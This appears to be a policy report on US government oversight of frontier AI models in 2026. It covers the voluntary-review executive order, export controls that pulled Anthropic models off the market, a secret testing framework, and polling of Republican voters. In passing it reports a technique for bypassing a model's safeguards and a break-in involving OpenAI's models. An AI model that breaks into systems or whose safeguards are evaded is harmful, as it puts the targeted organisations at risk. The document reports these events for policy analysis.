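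The drafters ended up dividing the work. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, would decide what made a model powerful enough for review. Commerce got only a consulting role, through NIST. Neither the draft nor the signed order names CAISI.

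### The canceled ceremony

On May 20, Axios reported that under the draft, developers would voluntarily share models with the government "at least 90 days" before public release. The text that leaked after the cancellation, which Gizmodo printed in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, has "up to 90 days." Under the first wording, a participating developer would have to share a model at least three months before release, but under the second it could do so only a week before. Either the drafters softened the text at the last minute or Axios's sources described it loosely.

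The same day, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing in the Oval Office the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

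David Sacks's role is the best documented. Earlier that week, science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had briefed him on the order. He told them he could live with it but pushed for a shorter review window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. He then went directly to Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official, and warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Accounts differ on whether he called on Wednesday night or Thursday morning.

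Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less clear. The *Post* reported that calls from both men helped persuade Trump, and Axios also reported that they spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote on X that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had talked to Trump only afterward, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Semafor adds that the industry found sympathetic officials on Vance's staff and at the National Economic Council, whose director had proposed the strictest review of all.

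The *Post*'s own chronology partly supports the denials. It puts the two men's calls on Thursday afternoon, but Trump had told reporters about the postponement that morning. If those times are right, the calls may have reinforced his decision but cannot have caused it.

There were other explanations for the postponement. *Politico* reported that several chief executives could not come at such short notice and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photo opportunity. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". These explanations could all be true, since Trump would have needed little persuading to postpone the order if he had never much wanted it.

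Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both write for Lawfare, were struck by how mild the canceled order was. They concluded that voluntary review, which others had treated as a minimum, had become the most this administration would accept. They saw drawbacks in the draft, including a queue at the testing office if companies kept releasing models as fast as they had that year (six in one three-month period). But they argued that without any order, officials would keep deciding access to models privately, case by case, and would probably overreact after the first serious attack.

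### The signing on June 2

Trump signed the order twelve days later, without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving it despite Sacks's initial resistance.

The drafters changed very little. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the May draft. The maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The drafters also added the secretary of commerce to the list of officials to consult, where the May text had named only the director of NIST, who works for him. The remaining edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

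Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and Vance's former counsel, said that Sacks perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". The order's text seems to support this, because it gives the government a formal role before models are released, and Sacks had objected to any such role.

### Section 3, clause by clause

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about the government's own computers. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defenses and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only Section 3 sets up a review of frontier models. It gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland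 Security 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute assumed that the director would decide which models qualify, and told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

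The tests are classified, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered, though agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The tests also concern only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a dangerous biological virus would not be covered if it was poor at breaking into computers.

Under clause (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition, but officials have no power to demand a model they are worried about.

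Under clause (b)(ii), the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early so they can repair their systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and gets access first.

Much of the press wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press describes the government vetting models for up to a month before that release, and WIRED and The Standard make the same error. So does *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), although it quotes the correct wording further down. The law firm McDermott describes the clause accurately in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

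If a developer plans to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 15, the government could have it from August 2, 30 days before the partners and 74 days before the public. Reports that leave out the partners understate how long before the public the government could have the model. They also obscure a gap in the clause, which provides no date from which to count the 30 days if a developer skips the partners and sells to everyone at once.

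The 30 days are a maximum, so a participating developer could hand over its model only two days before the partners get it. Officials who receive a model must follow rules on confidentiality, security and the developer's intellectual property. The signed text does not settle whether early access for Washington would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that run their own tests, as Britain does. Axios's industry source had raised that question.

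Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government select the trusted partners together. In April the White House had blocked Anthropic's list of new Mythos users without any written procedure, and this clause would make such involvement routine for developers that join. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein pointed out that the same clause in the draft would let officials pick winners and losers, which Wiles had said the administration would not do. A bank left off the list would have to wait longer to find and patch its flaws.

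Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 may be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for licensing, but not from using a power they already have under another law. Section 5 preserves the authority that agencies hold by statute, including the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Sacks therefore overstated the clause's effect when he praised the order, saying it "expressly forbids" such a system.

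The signed order also puts off deciding what to do about a model that reviewers consider unsafe, as sources told The Daily Signal on May 20 it would. Under this framework, officials could find that a model can attack a power grid and warn the developer, who could still release it.

### The letter, the draft and the order compared

| | Humans First letter, May 15 | Draft, May 21 | Signed order, June 2 |
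|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory testing and approval | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Risks covered | Hacking, bioweapons, financial markets, elections, military systems and others | Hacking | Hacking |
| Agency | None named | NSA director decides what is covered; Treasury, Pentagon and Homeland Security design the framework | The same, with the commerce secretary added as a consultant |
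| Time | Before deployment, with no deadline for officials | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Power to block a release | Yes | None | None |

### Reactions

The signatories and their allies welcomed the order but immediately called for stronger measures. The Standard reports that Humans First hailed the order but warned against relying on "Big Tech extremists to voluntarily do what is right". Brendan Steinhauser was pleased that the administration was taking the risks seriously, but said the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". His Alliance for Secure AI called on Congress to write the order into law and make the review mandatory.

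Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, gave the most specific response. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called the order "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted mandatory review of the most powerful systems and government power to block any that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. His proposal is close to the letter's request but narrower, because he tied the veto to national security alone.

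The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, saw nothing missing in the order. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, praised Trump for making sure that the national security agencies could test the most powerful models "in a voluntary and timely manner". The remaining work, in his view, was for the agencies to build the expertise to do it. Two groups that both speak for "America First" therefore disagreed about whether the order was the finished policy or a first step.

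The White House sided with Mahmood. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The letter's signatories had asked for approval only of potentially dangerous frontier models, so the White House was rejecting something broader than they wanted.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supported the order. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, said in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) that the order continued a "fiction of 'voluntarism'" and could let officials influence models' output as well as their security.

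### Did the letter affect the outcome?

There is little evidence that the letter influenced the order. Its main request was government approval, which the administration's plan had excluded by May 8, a week before Humans First sent the letter. WIRED credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the order. Wiles and Bessent already favored voluntary early access, and Cairncross had helped to draft it, so none of them needed Bannon to convince them.

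The order's text is better evidence of the letter's influence than the timing is. The only substantial change from the May draft moved the order further from the letter. The drafters cut the review window by two thirds, which Sacks and the industry had been asking for. If the letter had influenced the White House, the signed order would probably be closer to it than the draft was, perhaps with a test for biological weapons or some consequence for a model that fails.

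Trump did sign the order, after many people had assumed he never would, and a supporter of the letter could count that as a success. Gizmodo describes the letter as urging Trump to sign this order, and if so, the signatories got part of what they wanted. But the passages that news outlets quoted endorse "proposed policies" with mandatory approval, and this order bars using Section 3 for that. Anyone who credits the letter with the signing on June 2 also has to explain why it failed on May 21, when the order was ready to sign and Axios had published the letter only three days earlier.

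The letter may have indirectly helped get the order signed. The *Post* reported that the White House was struggling with a backlash against AI among Trump's own voters, and a list of more than 60 loyal supporters made that backlash harder to dismiss as a liberal cause. On May 26, Frazier and Rozenshtein cited the letter as a sign that Trump's coalition was divided, and thought his falling poll numbers might tempt him to try "AI populism". Trump signed the order a week later, which is consistent with pressure from his base having made doing nothing riskier. But worry about Mythos would explain the signing just as well, and that worry had already led to the draft before the letter was written.

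## How the government restricted model releases after June 2026

The order Trump signed on June 2 did not give any official the power to block a model. Ten days later, his administration forced two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back most of a release at the government's request.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public. It was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking ability. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI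 models* that the company's less powerful models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to Anthropic, officials said they acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The warning seems to have come from Amazon, which took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, and it became public only when Bloomberg printed it four days later.

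Anthropic disputed the reason. It said the technique would unlock Mythos's abilities in only one specific instance and leave the rest of the safeguards intact. It also said the same technique would get similar help from other models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. The company argued that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

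If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, because an attacker could have switched to the competitor's model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check the claim against the government's own assessment. Its wider argument, that recalling models over any bypass would leave almost nothing on the market, is easier to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute had found an automated way to break the safeguards on the best-defended systems.

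Some people in the industry thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again, after Trump's February ban on government use of its technology and the Pentagon's supply chain label. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised Trump's White House on AI, wrote on X that he could not tell whether this was a legal attack on one company or "extreme national-security hawkery", but that it was "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company's marketing. He noted that Anthropic had spent the spring describing Mythos as too dangerous to sell, and said "eventually a government takes you at your word". His criticism is fair, but it explains why officials were nervous better than why they chose this remedy.

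A senior administration official defended Lutnick to Axios: "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation. Officials did treat the two companies differently, though, making a request to OpenAI before its launch but giving Anthropic an order after its launch.

The controls lasted 18 days, according to the timeline in a letter from five senators (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, restoring the more dangerous of the two models first. That order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model.

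Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a license was "no longer required" for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it would start restoring access on July 1. Willison (2026) preserved the announcement on his blog.

The two sides negotiated in private. The senators later asked what legal authority officials had to tell a developer to modify a model, including when officials presented export controls as the alternative. The senators evidently suspected that something like this had happened, but their letter does not establish that it did.

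Anthropic's public response had much in common with the Humans First letter. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the June order met none of those conditions. Anthropic had published its own design for oversight two days before Lutnick wrote.

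### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It showed the government the model and its plans beforehand, and officials asked it to begin with a smaller release. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. In a post about the change, chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that phrase as evidence that officials were now approving releases.

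OpenAI followed a procedure that looked much like the one in the June 2 order, but it did so before the agencies finished the detailed framework in August.

No law required OpenAI to agree to the request. The government had shut down Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI had noticed. Its article offers no evidence of an explicit threat, but officials probably did not need to make one, because OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional so soon after the shutdown.

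Together with the White House's refusal in April to let Anthropic expand access to Mythos Preview, this makes three interventions in about ten weeks:

| Model | What officials did | Form | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opposed access for about 70 more organizations | Private objection | About five weeks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals, which ended all access | Order under export law | 18 days, with Mythos 5 partly back after 14 |
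| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited first release | Request | About 12 days until the reported green light |

Both June delays were shorter than the 30 days of early access that the June 2 order allows, so their unpredictability was a bigger problem for developers than their length. Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using, and OpenAI changed its launch at the last stage.

### The August framework

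On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News also asked and got the same confirmation without details, according to its article *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

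The next day, staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI went to the White House to go over the text. Officials had circulated an earlier draft, and companies had sent back changes. This time officials let people read the final version but not scan or photograph it, so even the companies involved were "relying on memory", Axios reported.

Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it and spoke anonymously. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The classified threshold may define the term more precisely, but most company staff cannot read it. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under security terms that both sides accept.

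The framework also lacks a process for companies to tell the public when an unreleased model causes harm in the real world, although officials presented it two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear who the "trusted partners" are and whether they include any foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether a developer in the framework may still share its model with other governments. This question matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has produced much of the public evidence on hacking.

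#### Open-weight models

The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Under one passage, no part of the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, so the exemption may not last.

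A practical argument for the exemption is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary scheme would not work for Chinese developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, naming two advanced Chinese models. He expected the government to deal with them through rules on access and federal purchasing. Officials had already considered several such measures, including putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies it names.

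That reasoning does not cover American open-weight models, whose developers could cooperate as easily as OpenAI does. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition. The framework is odd as a safety policy because it reviews only the models that a developer can switch off. An American company that dislikes the process can also avoid it by publishing its model's weights.

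#### Why the White House kept it secret

The administration has never fully explained its reasons in public. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for them, although officials had told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework later in August. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding comment from outside experts or doing something else.

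Security would justify withholding the hacking tests and the score that makes a model "covered", because a developer could otherwise train a model to stay just below that score. Security is a much weaker reason to hide how long a review takes, who runs it and what happens afterwards. Secrecy also works against a voluntary scheme. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies that missed the briefing might not join because they did not know what they would be joining. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules were no way to govern such an important technology.

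### The argument that this is licensing

Under de facto licensing, no law requires approval, but in practice developers wait for the government's consent before releasing a model. Ball made this argument early, writing in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) on June 26, the day of OpenAI's limited launch, that the June order had in reality created an involuntary approval system, as he had predicted when Trump signed it. He was most troubled that nobody knew the requirements for getting a license. Even the administration, he wrote, did not seem to know what a company would have to do before officials felt comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

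Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, made the longest version of the case. He also wrote the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, so the think tank and Lawfare count as one source here. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but he argues that together they amounted to one. Officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, and he says a company that controls none of those things effectively needs permission.

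Conner worries more about favoritism than about delay. Under secret rules, he writes, the government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

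Conner's think tank is liberal, but Adam Thierer of the right-leaning R Street Institute made a similar complaint. He said Trump's team seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. Axios called the pattern a "shadow AI policy", built from export controls, voluntary tests and purchasing rules instead of published regulations.

The administration has defended its approach as voluntary. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, the White House official who announced the framework in August called it voluntary, and no company has to submit a model. The export controls came from a different law, so officials can say they kept to the order's text. Their defenders could add that each intervention ended within weeks and that the hacking risk behind the interventions was real.

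None of this fully answers the objection, which is about what companies do rather than what the order says. The critics' case is stronger for the spring and early summer. In three cases, officials opposed a developer's plan for distributing a model, and the plan did not go ahead until they relented. There is much less evidence for the period since August. All three cases predate the framework, and its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that launched a model in the fall waited for approval or merely sent the government a copy as a courtesy.

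### Demands for disclosure

On August 4, the day of the White House briefing, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff sent the administration nine questions. They asked, among other things:

- what standard officials use to decide that a model is too risky, and how they tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability;
- which laws they rely on, and whether they will use export controls again on foreign nationals inside the United States;
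- which agencies and officials decide;
- what notice a company gets, how it can answer with technical evidence, and how it can appeal.

They addressed the letter to six people, including three Cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff, which suggests it was hard to tell who was in charge. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days.

The senators argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions drive customers toward Chinese models, though they did not oppose restricting dangerous models. As evidence, they said that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. They also said that the company OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help. The share price is at most evidence of what investors expected. The refusals are a real problem for defenders, but they came from American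 companies' safeguards, and the senators only suggested that fear of the government made those safeguards stricter.

Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview. The large developers had helped edit the draft and knew roughly what officials would look for, while smaller competitors had to guess. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that public safety rules fail if only the companies have read them. Representative Lori Trahan argued that civilians should do the work and pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill she had helped introduce.

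Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organized the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Most of the signers are consumer, civil liberties or progressive groups, but the R Street Institute, Americans for Prosperity and Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also signed. The signers accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that Congress could not sensibly write a law on frontier AI without seeing the rules already in use.

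The White House had still not published the text of its framework for testing AI models on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

### The testing center's independence

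The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, used to publish reports on the models it examined, which might have told outsiders something about the reviews. Officials told it to pause those reports while they carried out the June order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the department to explain. He was especially concerned that the center had no permanent director and would not publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

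In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the center jointly with him. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

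*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. The head of the center's parent institute was also the center's acting director. The center's annual allocation was $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer gave a figure of $15 million, which included a loan. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

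Critics told AP they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others saw an advantage, since a small office may get more money and attention if people near the president listen to it. Both could happen. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect tampering, because the testers no longer publish and now answer, at least informally, to the people who decide what to do with their work. As Transformer points out, the center's responsibilities are not written into law, so the administration can change them at will.

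### The September accord and the December deadlines

After the summer's break-ins, Trump asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the plan also covers protection against models gaining unauthorized access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

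The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had made his AI czar in October. The intelligence agencies had competed with Commerce for control of testing in the spring, and one of their officials now had the coordinating job. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

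The meeting strengthened the agreement a little. Semafor wrote that it "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the promises remain voluntary, and no part of the agreement lets an official or an auditor stop a release. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

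### Comparison with what the letter asked for

The signatories wanted a government official who could stop a dangerous release, and after June 12 several officials seemed to have that power. Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic, Bessent received Amazon's warning, and Cairncross ran technical meetings while complaining that the Treasury was too involved. According to Transformer, at least six officials, including the staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff, weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. Clayton now coordinates them, but nobody has said publicly that he approves models.

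Developers cannot look up the standard for restricting a model. The only standard on record is the reason officials gave Anthropic in June, and Anthropic says GPT-5.5 would have failed it. There is also no appeal procedure. Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed them.

The May letter did not ask for a published standard, a named agency or an appeal, and the government's restrictions largely lacked them. Much of what happened that summer shows why Anthropic and Conner wanted clear rules and court review. The letter that Anthropic received on June 12 could have come from an official who had a personal grudge, had good evidence or had misread a technical report, and a customer who lost access that evening could not have known which.

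In other respects, the practice falls well short of the request. The signatories wanted mandatory testing of every potentially dangerous frontier model before deployment. Officials acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Under the framework, developers that submit nothing still face no government test, and the framework does not cover developers that publish their weights.

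## Republican voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Amy Kremer says ordinary voters are on her side. AI companies can outspend her group, she told Transformer, but "what they cannot buy off is the people". The polls partly support her. Most Republicans like the idea of government testing before release, and a majority probably want it to be compulsory, but there is much less evidence that they would change their vote over it.

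### What pollsters asked Republicans

The highest figures come from groups that want more regulation. On May 22, a week after Humans First sent its letter, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. According to Kahn, 79% favored government testing of AI models before release, and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions, so these figures are hard to judge.

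Two other groups published their full questionnaires. Brad Carson's Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) commissioned *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for which the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. Kremer's figure that 77% of Republicans want guardrails on AI comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, only about 339 of whom were Republicans. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about seven points for the Republicans.

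Pollsters without a stake in AI policy also found concern about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran a poll for Fox News (2026) on May 15–18, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also polled Americans on AI in 2026.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, shortened | Republicans' answers |
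|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | Should testing be voluntary, required by law, or neither? | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% neither |
| ARI, May 8–10 | The same | If experts find a serious cyber or biological threat, should the government be able to delay release? | 81% yes, 8% no |
| Fox News, May 15–18 | Republicans among 1,002 registered voters | Should AI rules put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 77% protecting the public |
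| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | About 339 Republicans | Guardrails or no regulation? | 77% guardrails, 9% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11 | The same | Required or voluntary government review before release? | 62% required, 24% voluntary |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Republicans in a national poll | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 53% too little |

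Kremer's 77% figure does not show support for the government approval she asked Trump for, because neither option in the poll question mentioned an official who approves models. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the question as "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" Under "no regulation", developers would have no new duties and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks such as bioweapons.

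The question about required or voluntary review is more useful because it resembles the choice between the May letter and the order Trump signed on June 2. Republicans preferred required review by 62% to 24%. But the question didn't say what would happen to a model that failed, so even this result is better evidence of support for the letter's request for testing than for its request for a veto.

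### How the wording changes the answer

One question in ARI's questionnaire inflates support for regulation. Pollsters asked Republicans how the government should approach "risky AI systems" and offered a safety review like the one for new drugs (50%), mandatory government approval before release (41%), or "neither" (9%). The first two figures could easily be added together and reported as 91% of Republicans wanting compulsory review or approval.

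Two questions earlier, the same 750 people could also choose voluntary testing, and 216 of them preferred either that or no testing standards at all. Only 69 people later chose "neither", so at least 147, about a fifth of the sample, rejected compulsory testing and then picked a compulsory system when voluntary testing was no longer an option.

Mentioning Trump probably also raises Republican support for testing. When ARI described government testing as a plan that President Trump was considering, 76% of Republicans supported it. Support was 65% when the AI Policy Institute described similar testing without naming Trump and included critics' warning that it could slow American AI development. The surveys used different samples a month apart, so the 11-point gap has several possible causes, but some Republicans may have backed testing because they support Trump.

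Survey questions about blocking a model usually assume that the danger is real. ARI asked what should happen "if national security experts determined" that a system posed a serious threat. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults of all parties, reported that 80% supported federal authority to block a system "found to pose a risk". Few people would want to release a model that experts had found dangerous. The dispute in Washington is about whether officials would judge correctly, how long they would take and whether they would abuse the power. Respondents can support the veto in principle without having considered any of this.

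In a Fox News poll early in 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president, whom Humans First asked to act. These figures cover all voters, and Republicans may trust a president of their own party more. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Republicans were divided on whether the government would do so, while most Democrats and independents doubted it.

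The advocacy groups could have gotten higher numbers without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which results to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents the opponents' arguments in several questions and still found majorities for oversight each time, from 59% to 78% of all voters depending on the wording.

The argument about China doesn't seem to reverse the result either. In April the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most would. Republicans were the most reluctant, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

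Probably around 60–70% of Republicans prefer mandatory review to a voluntary arrangement. Support for a veto may well be higher when a poll question specifies a proven threat, but nobody has shown how much of that support would remain if the question raised mistakes, delays and political favoritism.

### Support for a rule is not a vote

A politician can safely ignore a popular idea if few people choose candidates based on it. Suppose that 70 of every 100 Republicans want mandatory approval, but only two would abandon a senator who opposed it. The senator risks two votes and might gain more from a donor's television ads. Gun owners and farmers have long won policy fights with far fewer supporters, because many of them vote on that issue alone.

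The polls provide little evidence of whether voters will base their votes on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May to choose the most important economic issue, 58% chose the cost of living. AI was not among the options, so the result doesn't show how voters would rank it, but it does show what AI had to compete with. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69% of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean they would vote on it themselves.

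In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described candidates as "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone", although both sides had by then spent tens of millions of dollars trying to make the issue decisive.

### The money on both sides

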